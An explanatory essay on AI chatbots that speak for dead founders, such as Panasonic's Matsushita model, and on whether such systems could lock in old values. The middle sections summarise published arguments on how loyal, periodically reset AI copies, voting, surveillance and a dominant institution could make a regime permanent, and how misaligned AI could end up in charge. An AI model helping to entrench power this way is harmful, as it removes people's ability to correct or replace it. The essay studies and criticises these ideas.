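# AI simulations of founders and past authorities, and whether they would lock in old values

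## What simulated founders are and what value lock-in means

A simulated founder is an AI system that answers in the name of a dead founder, political leader or religious authority. Companies, churches and libraries already run simple ones. Some writers on the long-term future argue that later systems could keep ruling on new questions in these figures' names for as long as an institution wanted, so the values of a few people from the past might stay in force indefinitely.

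### Panasonic's model of Konosuke Matsushita

On 27 November 2024 Panasonic Holdings, the Japanese electronics group, announced an AI model of Konosuke Matsushita, who started the company in Osaka in 1918 and died in 1989. Japanese businesspeople call him the "god of management". The Japan Times reported that the company drew on his writings, speeches and more than 3,000 voice recordings. Panasonic wanted to pass his founding vision on to the next generation because fewer people remain who learned from him in person. It also hoped to develop the model further so that it could help with business decisions. TechSpot described that help as guidance based on what Matsushita would have done, and noted that the company's current Basic Management Policy rests on his philosophy.

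Panasonic built the model with the Matsuo Institute, a company affiliated with the University of Tokyo. *「松下幸之助」再現AIシステムの開発* (Onishi, Takagishi and colleagues, 2025) describes four AI models working in sequence. One transcribes the user's speech, one writes a reply, one turns the reply into Matsushita's voice, and one generates video of him speaking. The system writes replies using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. To prepare the passages, the developers took a collection of Matsushita's sayings, put old-fashioned phrasing into standard Japanese, removed duplicates, and paired each saying with an invented question that it could answer. Their instructions to the language model describe the circumstances in which he spoke, such as the Depression and the postwar recovery, and steer it towards his statements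 on certain central themes.

Eight people from Panasonic's history office and the PHP Institute, a think tank that Matsushita founded, scored the system over three rounds. On a five-point scale, accuracy rose from 2.70 to 3.90 and likeness to his way of speaking from 3.06 to 4.45. The raters know the material well but work for organisations with a stake in how people remember him. Because "accuracy" here meant agreement with the historical record, the scores are weak evidence of how the model handles questions Matsushita never considered, which business decisions today will often involve.

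The tuning changed the content of the answers as well as their style. When the developers asked what matters most in management, the early version answered "enthusiasm". The later version answered "respect for people", one of the themes they had told the model to prioritize. Matsushita may well have held both views, but the developers' choice, made more than thirty years after his death, determined which one the model presented as his top priority.

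Onishi and colleagues set out to reproduce the founder's thought faithfully, but Panasonic has since described the model more modestly. In a footnote to its May 2026 interview *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO*, the company explained that the AI is "not intended to replicate or represent" Matsushita himself and only conveys his philosophy and way of thinking. One speaker was Yutaka Matsuo, the AI researcher the institute is named after and an outside director of Panasonic since June 2025. Speaking of AI in general, he said that it should support the analysis and that humans should make the final value judgment. There is no public report of Panasonic using the model for a business decision.

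Employees were consulting Matsushita's ideas before the AI model existed. Kato (2005), in *今日的視点から幸之助思想を訴求する歴史館特別展*, recounts that the company's museum holds an exhibition each year in the week of the anniversary of Matsushita's death. Since 2001, the museum has chosen themes close to the company's current problems so that employees can study how he would have thought and acted. Visitors had to work out the answer for themselves and could disagree about it, whereas the AI model gives them an answer in his voice.

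### Four kinds of simulation

Several quite different technologies can make a dead person seem to speak. The difference that matters most for lasting authority is how each handles subjects the person never addressed.

A scripted likeness copies a person's face and voice, but other people write the words, so it can't address a new question until a scriptwriter supplies an answer. Film studios made such likenesses before the current wave of AI. TechSpot mentions the computer-generated Peter Cushing, an actor who died in 1994, in the film *Rogue One*. Campaigners have since used AI to stage appearances by dead politicians.

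A chatbot composes its own replies. Its makers either train it on a person's writings or prompt a general language model with them. Panasonic's AI Matsushita is one example. Fortune's *Japan's 'god of management' has come back as an AI avatar* (2024) describes two religious ones. Japanese researchers launched an AI Buddha in 2022 with around 1,000 teachings from Buddhist texts, and a Swiss church installed an AI Jesus in 2024 that could answer in 100 languages. Such chatbots will usually answer any question. When the old texts don't cover it, the answer comes from the underlying language model, which has learned mostly from people who lived later. Fortune reports that when the AI Matsushita was asked in a demonstration whether a good life has to be a long one, it replied that the secret is "to remember the spirit of youth". A reader cannot tell from the reply how much of it Matsushita ever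 said.

A historically bounded model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. One example is Talkie, whose makers hope the cutoff will keep later opinions out of its answers. It represents the writing of a period rather than the mind of one person, although a user can ask it to play someone from that period.

The remaining kind is hypothetical. A whole-brain emulation would be a working copy of a particular human brain running on a computer. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) think it plausible that emulation would arrive soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An institution could then store a whole mind and question it about its views in any detail. They also describe a substitute in case emulation never arrives. An AGI would talk at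 length with an institution's founders while they were alive, learn how they would settle a wide range of borderline cases, and store a large amount of data about them so that it could later predict their opinions.

As of December 2026, scripted likenesses, chatbots and historically bounded models exist. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and no AI system yet meets the definition of AGI that Finnveden and colleagues use. The strongest claims about simulated founders concern brain emulations and AGI, but nearly all the direct evidence comes from chatbots.

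### Four roles an institution can give a simulation

A simulation's accuracy does not determine how much power it has. Even a crude chatbot could run a company if the shareholders agreed to obey it, and a perfect emulation could be used only to greet museum visitors.

A simulation used as a memorial helps people learn about someone or remember them, and nothing else depends on its answers. For example, visitors to a library in the Japanese prefecture of Mie can talk with an AI version of Matsuo Basho, a haiku poet who lived more than 300 years ago (Ziegler, 2026, *Japan erweckt den Haiku-Dichter Matsuo Basho mit künstlicher Intelligenz wieder zum Leben*).

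A simulated founder used as an adviser gives opinions that people weigh before deciding for themselves. The clearest example is the "President AI" at Toridoll Holdings, which runs the Marugame Seimen noodle restaurants. It imitates the company's living founder, Takaya Awata, as News On Japan's *Marugame Seimen Introduces President AI* reported in September 2026. The company has grown to about 7,000 employees, and Awata's thinking no longer reached front-line staff. Product developers already use the system. Awata wants staff to treat it as a sounding board and insists that "the person themselves makes the conclusion". In one test, he and the system were both asked what customers expect from the restaurants. The system gave the longer answer, and Awata said it covered everything he had left unsaid. Because he is alive, he can also disown an answer the system gives, which a dead founder cannot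 do.

A simulation becomes an authoritative interpreter when an institution accepts its reading of the founder's words as the correct one. People still make the decisions, but nobody can win an argument by claiming that the founder meant something else. Many communities already have a canonised authority, a person or text whose rulings they treat as binding after the author can no longer amend them. Scriptures and constitutions are examples. People now argue over how to fill the gaps these authorities leave, and they would have much less to argue about if an interpreter answered every question.

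A simulation acting as a decision-maker issues rulings that take effect without anyone's further consent, such as appointing a successor or vetoing a merger. TechSpot wondered whether Panasonic's plan might be a first step towards companies led by AI versions of long-dead chief executives. None of the organisations named so far has made a simulation a decision-maker or an authoritative interpreter.

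Panasonic's model, as the company now describes it, is a memorial with a teaching purpose. The aim announced in 2024 would make it an adviser. It could become an interpreter without anyone deciding it should, because the company's management policy rests on Matsushita's philosophy. An employee who rejected the model's answer might seem to be rejecting the policy. Whether that happens would depend on how freely people at Panasonic feel they can disagree with the model.

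### Lock-in and entrenchment

Finnveden and colleagues start from a general definition of lock-in. An important feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given moment if it was truly uncertain beforehand, and if afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial chance of happening. By "chance" they mean roughly the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations. Human extinction would count as lock-in because it rules out every other future.

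Value lock-in applies the idea to what powerful actors care about. Before the event, those actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value outside it. Finnveden and colleagues call this *global* value lock-in, and they include cases that eventually end if they last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is. A company that obeyed its simulated founder for two centuries would fall far short of this, both because the period is too short and because it would be one actor among many, whose arrangements competitors or courts could overturn.

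In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier applied the term "lock-in" when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Unlike the similar-sounding definition above, this one depends on what someone is able to do, so it needs to specify who. Suppose a world government lets a simulated founder settle all disputes, and builds AI guards that dislike any change to the arrangement. The guards have the means to end it but will never want to. It is unclear from Ord's wording whether change is then impossible. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only how probable change is, and in this example it is very improbable.

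They admit that their definition puts a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions for all time in the same category as a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. Many people would fear the ruler and admire the society, so calling something locked in does not by itself mean that it is bad.

Entrenchment is weaker than lock-in and far more common. Entrenching a value or rule makes it harder to change, but not impossible. In 1919, for example, opponents of alcohol in the United States entrenched their view about as firmly as American law allows. They wrote a ban on making and selling alcohol into the Constitution, where repeal would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. No constitutional amendment had ever been repealed, and many people on both sides expected this one to stand, but it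 was repealed in 1933.

Entrenchment can still lead to lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution need not become perfectly stable all at once. It might first secure itself for a few decades, then use those decades to secure the next few centuries, with no clear moment when its values became fixed. A simulated founder that only advises at first could in principle be an early step in this process. But such a step is weak evidence of eventual lock-in, since most entrenched rules have never led to it.

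### Moral change and moral progress

Moral change is any shift in the values that a community holds or acts on. Moral progress is a shift for the better, so recognising it requires some standard of what is better. Even an enormous moral change may not be progress. For example, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that agriculture, by bringing people together in larger groups, probably moved societies from egalitarian values towards greater acceptance of hierarchy, which few people today would call progress. Values can also change unintentionally through value drift, in which an institution slowly comes to act on aims that none of its members chose.

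Simulated founders raise two questions. The first is whether they would make moral change less likely, which depends on how institutions and technologies behave. The second is whether that would be a loss, which depends on whose values the simulation would hold in place and what would otherwise replace them. Anyone who assumes that later values are better has answered the second question without examining any cases.

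Writers have defended four positions. The first is that simulated founders would fix values permanently, because a founder who never dies and can rule on every new question would block the usual ways that values change. The second is that founders should bind later generations to some extent, since a society may need firm commitments to protect basic rights from its own later majorities. The third is that living people would control what a simulated founder says, so it would mainly add to the power of whoever builds and runs it. The fourth is that traditions would keep changing, because communities have always found new meanings in fixed authorities and would do the same with a simulated one.

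## The case that simulated founders would fix values permanently

The most detailed case for the first position comes from *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote about long-lived institutions in general, but such an institution could use a simulated founder. They argue that AGI would let people preserve many different values in fine detail and build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years. Their sample goals include reverence for a particular religion, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and "Always do what some particular group of humans would have wanted".

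### Storing a founder's judgment

Eventually a question comes up that written instructions don't answer. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible. The people who wrote it influence today's world more than people who lived before writing, but they left too little detail for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies raise. Later readers have to fill in what is missing, and different generations fill it in differently.

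An institution that had stored its founder's mind, or that had an AGI which had interviewed the founder at length, could ask it what the founder would think of a proposed change. People who wanted the change could then no longer argue that the founder had left the question open.

The institution would also have to keep the stored mind from decaying. Computers store information as discrete digits, so an institution can keep several copies of each digit and correct any that disagree with the majority. When a reader asked how much storage this would take, Finnveden gave an example that assumed about one bit in 67 billion flips each day, a failure rate for ordinary computer memory. At that rate, an unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. If the computer stores five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value each day, a petabyte (a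 million gigabytes) has about a 99.99% chance of lasting that long without an error.

Earthquakes and careless deletions can destroy all five copies at once, so he added backup stores at five sites around the world. He assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day and that someone replaces it within a day. The chance that at least one site is always working over a billion years is then about 99.96%. On these figures, protecting one petabyte for that long would take 25 petabytes of storage and a functioning civilisation that kept supplying electricity and new hardware.

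This part of the argument is hard to fault. The calculation assumes that errors affect each copy independently, which is reasonable for stray radiation and for copies stored on different continents. It does not establish whether the stored data described the founder correctly in the first place.

### Reset copies

Even a perfectly stored mind's values can change once it is running, because an AI system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and new ways of handling problems. Human values seem to consist of many overlapping habits and intuitions, so learning sometimes shifts them. Finnveden and colleagues cannot rule out that the same would happen in AGI. They also worry that an AI system's concepts could change. For example, an institution that exists to protect democracy could change course if its AI systems gradually came to mean something else by "democracy".

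Their remedy is to use a fresh copy of the stored judge for each question. When a new kind of question or a high-stakes decision comes up, the institution starts a copy in the judge's original state, tells it what it needs to know, and takes its ruling. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already imagined a government whose soldiers, officials and police were all copies of one trusted emulation, each replaced by a fresh copy after a short period of work.

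For jobs that need a longer memory than that, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that less experienced AI systems should supervise and repeatedly test the more experienced ones. They expect an institution with a complicated goal to keep the interpretation of that goal in one central place. Every other system would then only have to do what the central judge would want, and ask when unsure. If a copy of a founder were that judge, its interpretation would be authoritative, and no other part of the institution would have its own interpretation with which to challenge it.

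The institution could check for drift by giving a less-informed copy a short, accurate summary of what a better-informed copy now wants, and asking it whether the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken. It could also present the same arguments to different copies in different orders and see whether the rulings change. If some argument kept causing trouble, a very cautious institution could pick a safe but inferior option and keep all its systems away from that argument in future. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. When a commenter asked how any filter could reliably catch dangerous reasoning, Finnveden answered that an institution could do it by being "unreasonably conservative" and letting no AI do anything that looked like ethics, but added that this seemed like a bad idea.

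Resetting each copy also keeps a bad ruling from affecting the next case, because the copy learns nothing from earlier ones. In a human tradition, by contrast, one generation's misreading becomes part of what the next generation learns. Errors could still build up if the institution included past rulings in each briefing, as courts do with precedent.

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that repeatedly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might matter morally too. These problems do not count against feasibility, because the paper is partly about what unscrupulous people could do.

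### How far a majority vote helps

If individual copies sometimes err at random, the institution can consult several and follow the majority. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, each copy has a 10% chance of giving an answer the founder would have rejected, and the copies err independently. With three copies, the majority is wrong when exactly two err (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) or when all three do (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. With five copies, the majority is wrong when at least three err, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

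Copies of one mind are unlikely to err independently, though, because they start in the same state and someone has to brief them. Suppose 5% of the time a misleading briefing fools every copy, and otherwise they err independently as before. The overall error rate is then 5% plus 95% of the independent error rate.

| Copies voting | Error if all mistakes are independent | Error if a shared briefing misleads every copy 5% of the time |
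|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.3% |

A vote among a million copies would still be wrong 5% of the time. The percentages are illustrative, since no stored founder exists to measure. Voting protects stored data much better than it protects judgment because radiation damages separate memory chips at random, whereas identical minds reading the same page tend to make the same mistake.

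Finnveden and colleagues foresee part of this problem. They would brief the copies in different ways and let some advise on how to brief the others. That would lower the 5% to the extent that the briefings contained different mistakes. It would not help if all the briefings drew on the same faulty records, or if the fault lay in the stored mind. For example, Panasonic's developers told their AI Matsushita to prioritize certain themes. A thousand copies of it would share that priority, so every vote among them would reflect it.

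These errors weaken the claim that a founder's exact views would survive, but they do much less to prevent lock-in. If an institution misjudged its founder in 58 rulings out of a thousand, its values would still change little over time, because every new copy of the simulation would start with the same values. Even a badly inaccurate simulation could permanently fix values that were not the founder's.

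### Loyal staff and a dominant institution

A simulated founder's rulings have no effect unless someone carries them out. In the past, rulers depended on human supporters, and *AGI and Lock-in* notes that many states fell when those supporters launched a coup or let one succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that dictators need a coalition that can abandon them. If loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, the regime would not need the cooperation of anyone who wanted to end it.

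MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to scriptures and constitutions, which have helped religions and states last for centuries, partly because people can copy the texts unchanged. A regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. In effect, this would copy the whole regime, including the part that enforces the text.

Outsiders could still bring the institution down, as Germany's defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The strong form of the argument therefore assumes what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power. Its loyal AI systems would far outnumber the people or disloyal AI systems that could threaten it. In 2022, renting eight AI chips with perhaps the combined computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and prices were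 falling. If AI systems greatly outnumbered people, assigning one to watch each person full-time would take only a small share of total output.

They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its control. If it kept copies of everything important around the world, no local disaster could destroy it. If an asteroid or volcano darkened the sky for years, AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Apart from the universe running out of usable resources, the main threat they allow for is contact with an alien civilisation.

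The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2005, named two similar conditions for lasting totalitarianism: technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards world government.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let the population change the system by voting. Its dominance would fix values only if the people who set it up left out such a procedure.

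### MacAskill's constitution and his Stalin

The philosopher William MacAskill gave a shorter and more vivid version in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a single dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It then either lets the AGI run the country or builds military and police systems that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the enforcing AGIs have kept their goals as they learned.

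MacAskill likens the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. In his summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be "decisive".

The comparison overstates the founders' role. The power in his example reloads an AI trained on a document, which need not resemble anyone who wrote it. Simulations of Madison and Hamilton could disagree with each other, as the two men often did in life, or say they had changed their minds. An AGI that exists to enforce the text would have no reason to do either.

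MacAskill's other example does involve a simulated leader. In it, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s or trains an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. He could then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, which would both make decisions and carry them out. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons to think this regime would be less secure than it sounds. People's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. In a Politburo of Stalins, for example, each member would expect to be in charge. Human minds also drift in ways that a designed AI system need not. Modifying the copies or controlling them tightly might help, but Finnveden and his co-authors expect newly designed AI systems to give their makers more control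 over goals than emulations would. If so, staff would be harder to keep loyal to the leader's programme the more closely they resembled him.

### Where the argument needs a founder

An AI loyal to a written rule would be enough for most of these steps. Error correction protects any file, institutions can reset any AI system, and obedient staff and uncontested power work the same way whether the orders come from a founder's copy or a clause in a constitution. Finnveden and colleagues themselves say the stored judge could be a group of emulated people or an AI that interprets a rule. An institution needs a simulated founder only when its goal refers to a particular person's opinion and it has to find out what that person would have thought about a new question.

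The premise that the Bible's writers recorded too little for anyone to consult them also counts against simulating anyone else who is already dead. It applies, to a lesser degree, to Madison and Matsushita. Someone has to scan or interview a founder while the founder is alive. An institution could still let an AI answer in Madison's name and make the answers permanent, but it would be preserving guesses about his views.

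The values most at risk of being locked in this way therefore belong to people who are alive when AGI arrives. MacAskill similarly writes that the values of those who first gain power during that transition could shape the whole future. Those values would become old only later, as the world changed. He does see one way for the values of much earlier founders to last. By his count, the liberal values in the US Constitution have already lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built those values into AGI-enforced institutions, its founders would have steered the long-term future without anyone simulating them.

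### Conditions the argument depends on

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such institutions are feasible, but say little about whether anyone will build one. They call their arguments about storage and outside disruption solid, and are somewhat less certain that AI systems can acquire and keep the intended goals. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society could achieve it. They accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could not later change.

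MacAskill argues more directly that people will try to lock in their values. Rulers have purged their opponents throughout history, and anyone with strong values may think it reckless to leave the future open to a regime they despise. He also thinks a government could gradually turn a short hold on power into a permanent one, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". These motives make entrenchment more likely, but a living ruler who has just won lasting power has no obvious reason to hand it to a simulation of somebody else.

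The argument also assumes that developers can solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, their values would only need to be roughly right, and a dominant institution could take its time because it could ban competing AI. But the institution would first have to become dominant, possibly in a hurry, and Finnveden agreed in a reply to a reader that alignment with limited time "still seems like a hard problem". He and his co-authors think failure would probably leave misaligned AI systems in charge rather than restore ordinary politics, in which case a founder's wishes would have no influence.

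A single dominant power is far from assured. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists as a possible outcome of AGI that competitors soon catch up and governments adapt without much disruption. Finnveden conceded that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, but he still sees a real chance that rivals would agree on a stable joint institution, or that each would make itself stable behind strong defences. MacAskill adds that one country could lock in values within its own borders, or that two could sign a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforce. Shulman had earlier sketched how such a treaty might work, with joint inspection teams that contain loyal copies from each side and are regularly reset so that they can't carry secrets home. However, a treaty fixes only what the parties can agree on, so it would be more likely to preserve a compromise than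 one founder's full set of opinions.

The reset judge raises a different problem. The longer it has been in storage, the more someone must explain to it, and those explanations can change its mind. A fresh copy of a founder who opposed votes for women might read about a century of elections in which women voted and conclude that he was wrong. Finnveden and colleagues say that whether this counts as drift or learning depends on the institution's goal. If less-informed copies have the last word, they may treat the change as corruption and block it, but if the informed copy does, the founder can take part in moral change. The people who design the procedure have to make that choice, however accurately the founder is stored.

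Reflection could also lead different founders to the same conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that institutions that kept doing philosophy might come to behave similarly despite very different starting points, perhaps because some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In that case, many different value systems could be made permanent only in institutions that refused to pursue certain questions. Finnveden guesses that competent civilisations aiming for correct answers would probably find them, but is more pessimistic about those strongly attached to their current views. Institutions built to obey a founder seem likely to be among these, so convergence would protect them least from lock-in.

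### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson has questioned nearly every step of this case. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) replied to an earlier version in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, arguing that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, and their values often change greatly. Software never dies of old age either, but it changes and "consistently rots".

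In *Will World Government Rot?* Hanson explains how software decays. As programmers adapt a system to new features, hardware and customers, they tie together parts that used to be separate. Eventually any further change becomes so expensive that someone writes a replacement from scratch. Legal systems grow tangled in a similar way, and older firms tend to grow more slowly. Hanson asks whether a world government would decay too, and leaves the question open.

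Reset copies answer part of this objection. Software rots because people keep editing it, and nobody would edit the stored founder. But the systems around the founder would still have to adapt as they gathered evidence, wrote briefings and carried out rulings in a changing world, and they could rot as Hanson describes. The institution could avoid that by freezing everything, but it would then stagnate.

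Hanson had earlier criticised the copying scheme itself in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He doubted that a mind's values form a small file that engineers can separate from the rest, and thought finding and removing differences in values might be expensive. He also expected short-lived copies of one central mind to innovate much less, since copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again. He observed that in nature and in human organisations, strong value sharing is common at small scales, as in a single brain or team, but much weaker across a species or a nation. He added that property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains from cooperation more cheaply.

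The first of these problems does not arise in the later argument, because resetting the whole mind doesn't require anyone to locate its values. A stored founder who only judges cases also would not need to be good at every job. The competitive disadvantage is harder to dismiss, since an institution with rivals could fall behind if it spent heavily on supervision and innovated slowly. A dominant institution could survive both, so the reply works only if the institution becomes dominant first.

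In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that immortality would lead to a takeover, because a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. He thought only one scenario in MacAskill's book came close to producing a takeover, in which a single AI system very rapidly improves itself far beyond everyone else, and he was sceptical of it. MacAskill has since offered other routes to lock-in. If AI makes growth accelerate, a small early lead could become decisive. If defence becomes much easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely. These routes weaken Hanson's objection, but they rest on forecasts about growth and warfare that nobody can yet test. Hanson also expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which would prevent values from being fixed forever but could still let them last the millions of years that count as value lock-in.

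Hanson sees more danger in MacAskill's own remedy, a long period of moral debate before humanity takes any irreversible step, with institutions strong enough to limit competition between value systems in the meantime. He replied that a central power able to limit that competition could itself end up locking values in. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he admitted that he had worried about a world government decaying or destroying civilisation, but had missed the most worrying possibility, that it might be competent and have bad values.

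## The case for letting founders bind their successors, and its limits

Permanent rule would be dangerous in the wrong hands, as Hanson warned, but some good things are worth little unless they last. A ban on weapons of mass destruction fails if one government breaks it once. A right to criticise the government offers little protection if a majority can suspend it at will. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people might want to secure such things for a very long time, and that a society may need some stability to keep bad values from becoming permanent later. Successors who inherit no binding rules could impose their own on every later generation.

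### Promises that outlast the people who made them

Successors often have reasons to break the rules they inherit. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) gives the example of Brazil's 1934 constitution, which would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from winning re-election in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and more time in office. Value drift can also take an institution away from its purpose without anyone breaking a rule.

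Merely expecting a promise to be broken can do harm. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a well-known model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite facing a likely revolution would rather share its wealth than fight. The poor expect the elite to stop sharing once the danger has passed, so they revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem, because voters then set the taxes and the elite can't easily take the vote back.

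Countries face a similar problem when their relative strength is changing. Suppose two neighbours dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. Each would lose 20 in a war, and the winner would take the whole territory. They are equally strong now, so each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, which is less than the 50 each would get by splitting the territory. But the northern country is growing, and in ten years it would win a war four times out of five. The southern country could then expect only 20 − 20 = 0 from fighting, so the north could demand nearly all the territory. If the south foresees this, it may attack now, and each country can then expect 30 instead of 50.

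An AI that both countries trusted to enforce the even split would remove the reason for war. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could design such a system together, with goals that represent a compromise and enough military power to enforce them. In ten years the north would gain by breaking the agreement, so the system is useful only if it can keep enforcing it against the north's wishes. That ability would also make the system dangerous if the agreement turned out to be bad.

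A simulated founder could offer an opinion on questions that a written charter leaves open. That is most useful when everyone accepts that the aim is to carry out one person's purpose, as in a charity with a single donor. It would be a handicap between rivals. The south would have little reason to trust a simulation of the north's founder, and simulations of both founders might continue the old argument. Negotiators also sometimes leave a clause vague because they couldn't agree on it, and then a simulation has no shared intention to recover. Both sides would probably find it easier to trust an AI trained on the agreed text and on agreed rules for settling doubtful cases. The need for lasting promises is therefore a better argument for lasting rules than for simulating founders.

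### Jefferson's 19 years

Thomas Jefferson denied that the dead had any right to make lasting rules. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, he argued from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use and profit from property without owning it. On this view, each generation must pass on the earth without leaving its debts to the next. Jefferson accepted that heirs often have to pay a dead man's debts, but only because their society's laws require it. He held that no such law governs relations between generations, which he compared to independent nations.

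To work out how long a law could rightfully last, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looked instead for the point at which most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be dead. He took a table by the French naturalist Buffon of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at those ages. Half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that anyone who enforced a constitution, law or public debt for longer than that would be using force without right.

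In one of his examples of what he wanted to prevent, Louis XV's generation borrows money from Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years, and promises 12⅝% a year forever after that. (That is roughly what a 5% loan would cost each year if the lenders added 19 years of unpaid interest to the debt.) The borrowers spend the money on eating and drinking and then die, leaving the debt to people who received none of it.

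Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike, and replied that repeal is much harder than it sounds. The people can't assemble themselves, their representatives are unequal and sometimes corrupt, and factions take over public councils. A law that lapses unless renewed is easier to control than one that stays until repealed. Jefferson's point would apply with more force if a simulated founder had a say over repeal, because the founder would be one more obstacle.

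Keeping a founder "alive" would not extend Jefferson's term either, since the term ends when most of the adults who made the law have died. Even if a perfect emulation of one signatory counted as a living person, it would be only one person. The term would extend indefinitely only if most of the population lived on in the same way.

### Madison's reply, premise by premise

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, Madison questioned every part of Jefferson's argument except the mortality figures. As he restated it, the argument was that the earth belongs to the living, so they can bind only themselves; that the majority binds the whole society; and that most adults die within 19 years. It followed that no public act is valid for longer than 19 years, or valid at all without express consent.

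Madison first argued that the living inherit from nature only the unimproved earth, and that the dead made the improvements. Those who benefit from the improvements are therefore obliged to carry out the wishes the dead attached to them. He added that some debts benefit people not yet born. Borrowing to defeat an invader, for example, spares many later generations from conquest, and he thought the United States might have taken on its existing debt mainly for posterity's sake. But he held that the living should never owe more than the dead had advanced them.

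Madison next asked why a majority may bind a minority. He thought this power came from an agreement people made for convenience, which originally needed everyone's assent. People born later never gave theirs, so unless their silence counts as assent, either every newcomer must approve every law or majorities have no authority over them. This is his best argument, because Jefferson's own calculation relies on majority rule. If tacit assent can justify majority rule, it can also justify keeping an old law that nobody has tried to repeal.

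Madison's remaining objections were practical. A constitution that expired every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, stir up factions, and risk leaving the country with no lawful government if renewal came late. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would expire with them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work for distant rewards. He also argued that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing bad laws would make it hard to renew good ones.

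These arguments defend old constitutions better than they would defend a simulated founder. Madison could treat the dead as creditors because they had already done their part and could ask for nothing more. A simulation could keep making new demands for centuries, and unless its rulings were valuable in themselves, the living would eventually owe more than they had received. Tacit assent also assumes that people who object can act on their objections. If a simulated founder could veto any change, people might stay silent only because they had given up. Madison liked Jefferson's principle as a way to discourage the living from placing unfair burdens on their successors, and doubted only that it could work as a general rule.

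### How long constitutions have lasted

Constitutions have lasted about as long as Jefferson thought they should. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half last more than 19 years. Their 2007 working paper covered 792 constitutions since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years, and they estimated that only 19% last 50 years. Western European constitutions lasted 32 years on average and African ones about 10. In Leviton's interview *Made to Be Broken*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert put the average for democracies at 43 years.

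The match with Jefferson's figure of 19 years is probably a coincidence. He expected a law to lose its authority as the people who made it died, but Elkins and colleagues found that coups, defeat in war and internal conflict made a constitution more likely to be replaced. The risk was highest when constitutions were around 10 and 35 years old, with no peak at 19. Many constitutions have ended because a leader like Vargas found them inconvenient, which supports the case for binding successors more than it supports Jefferson's view.

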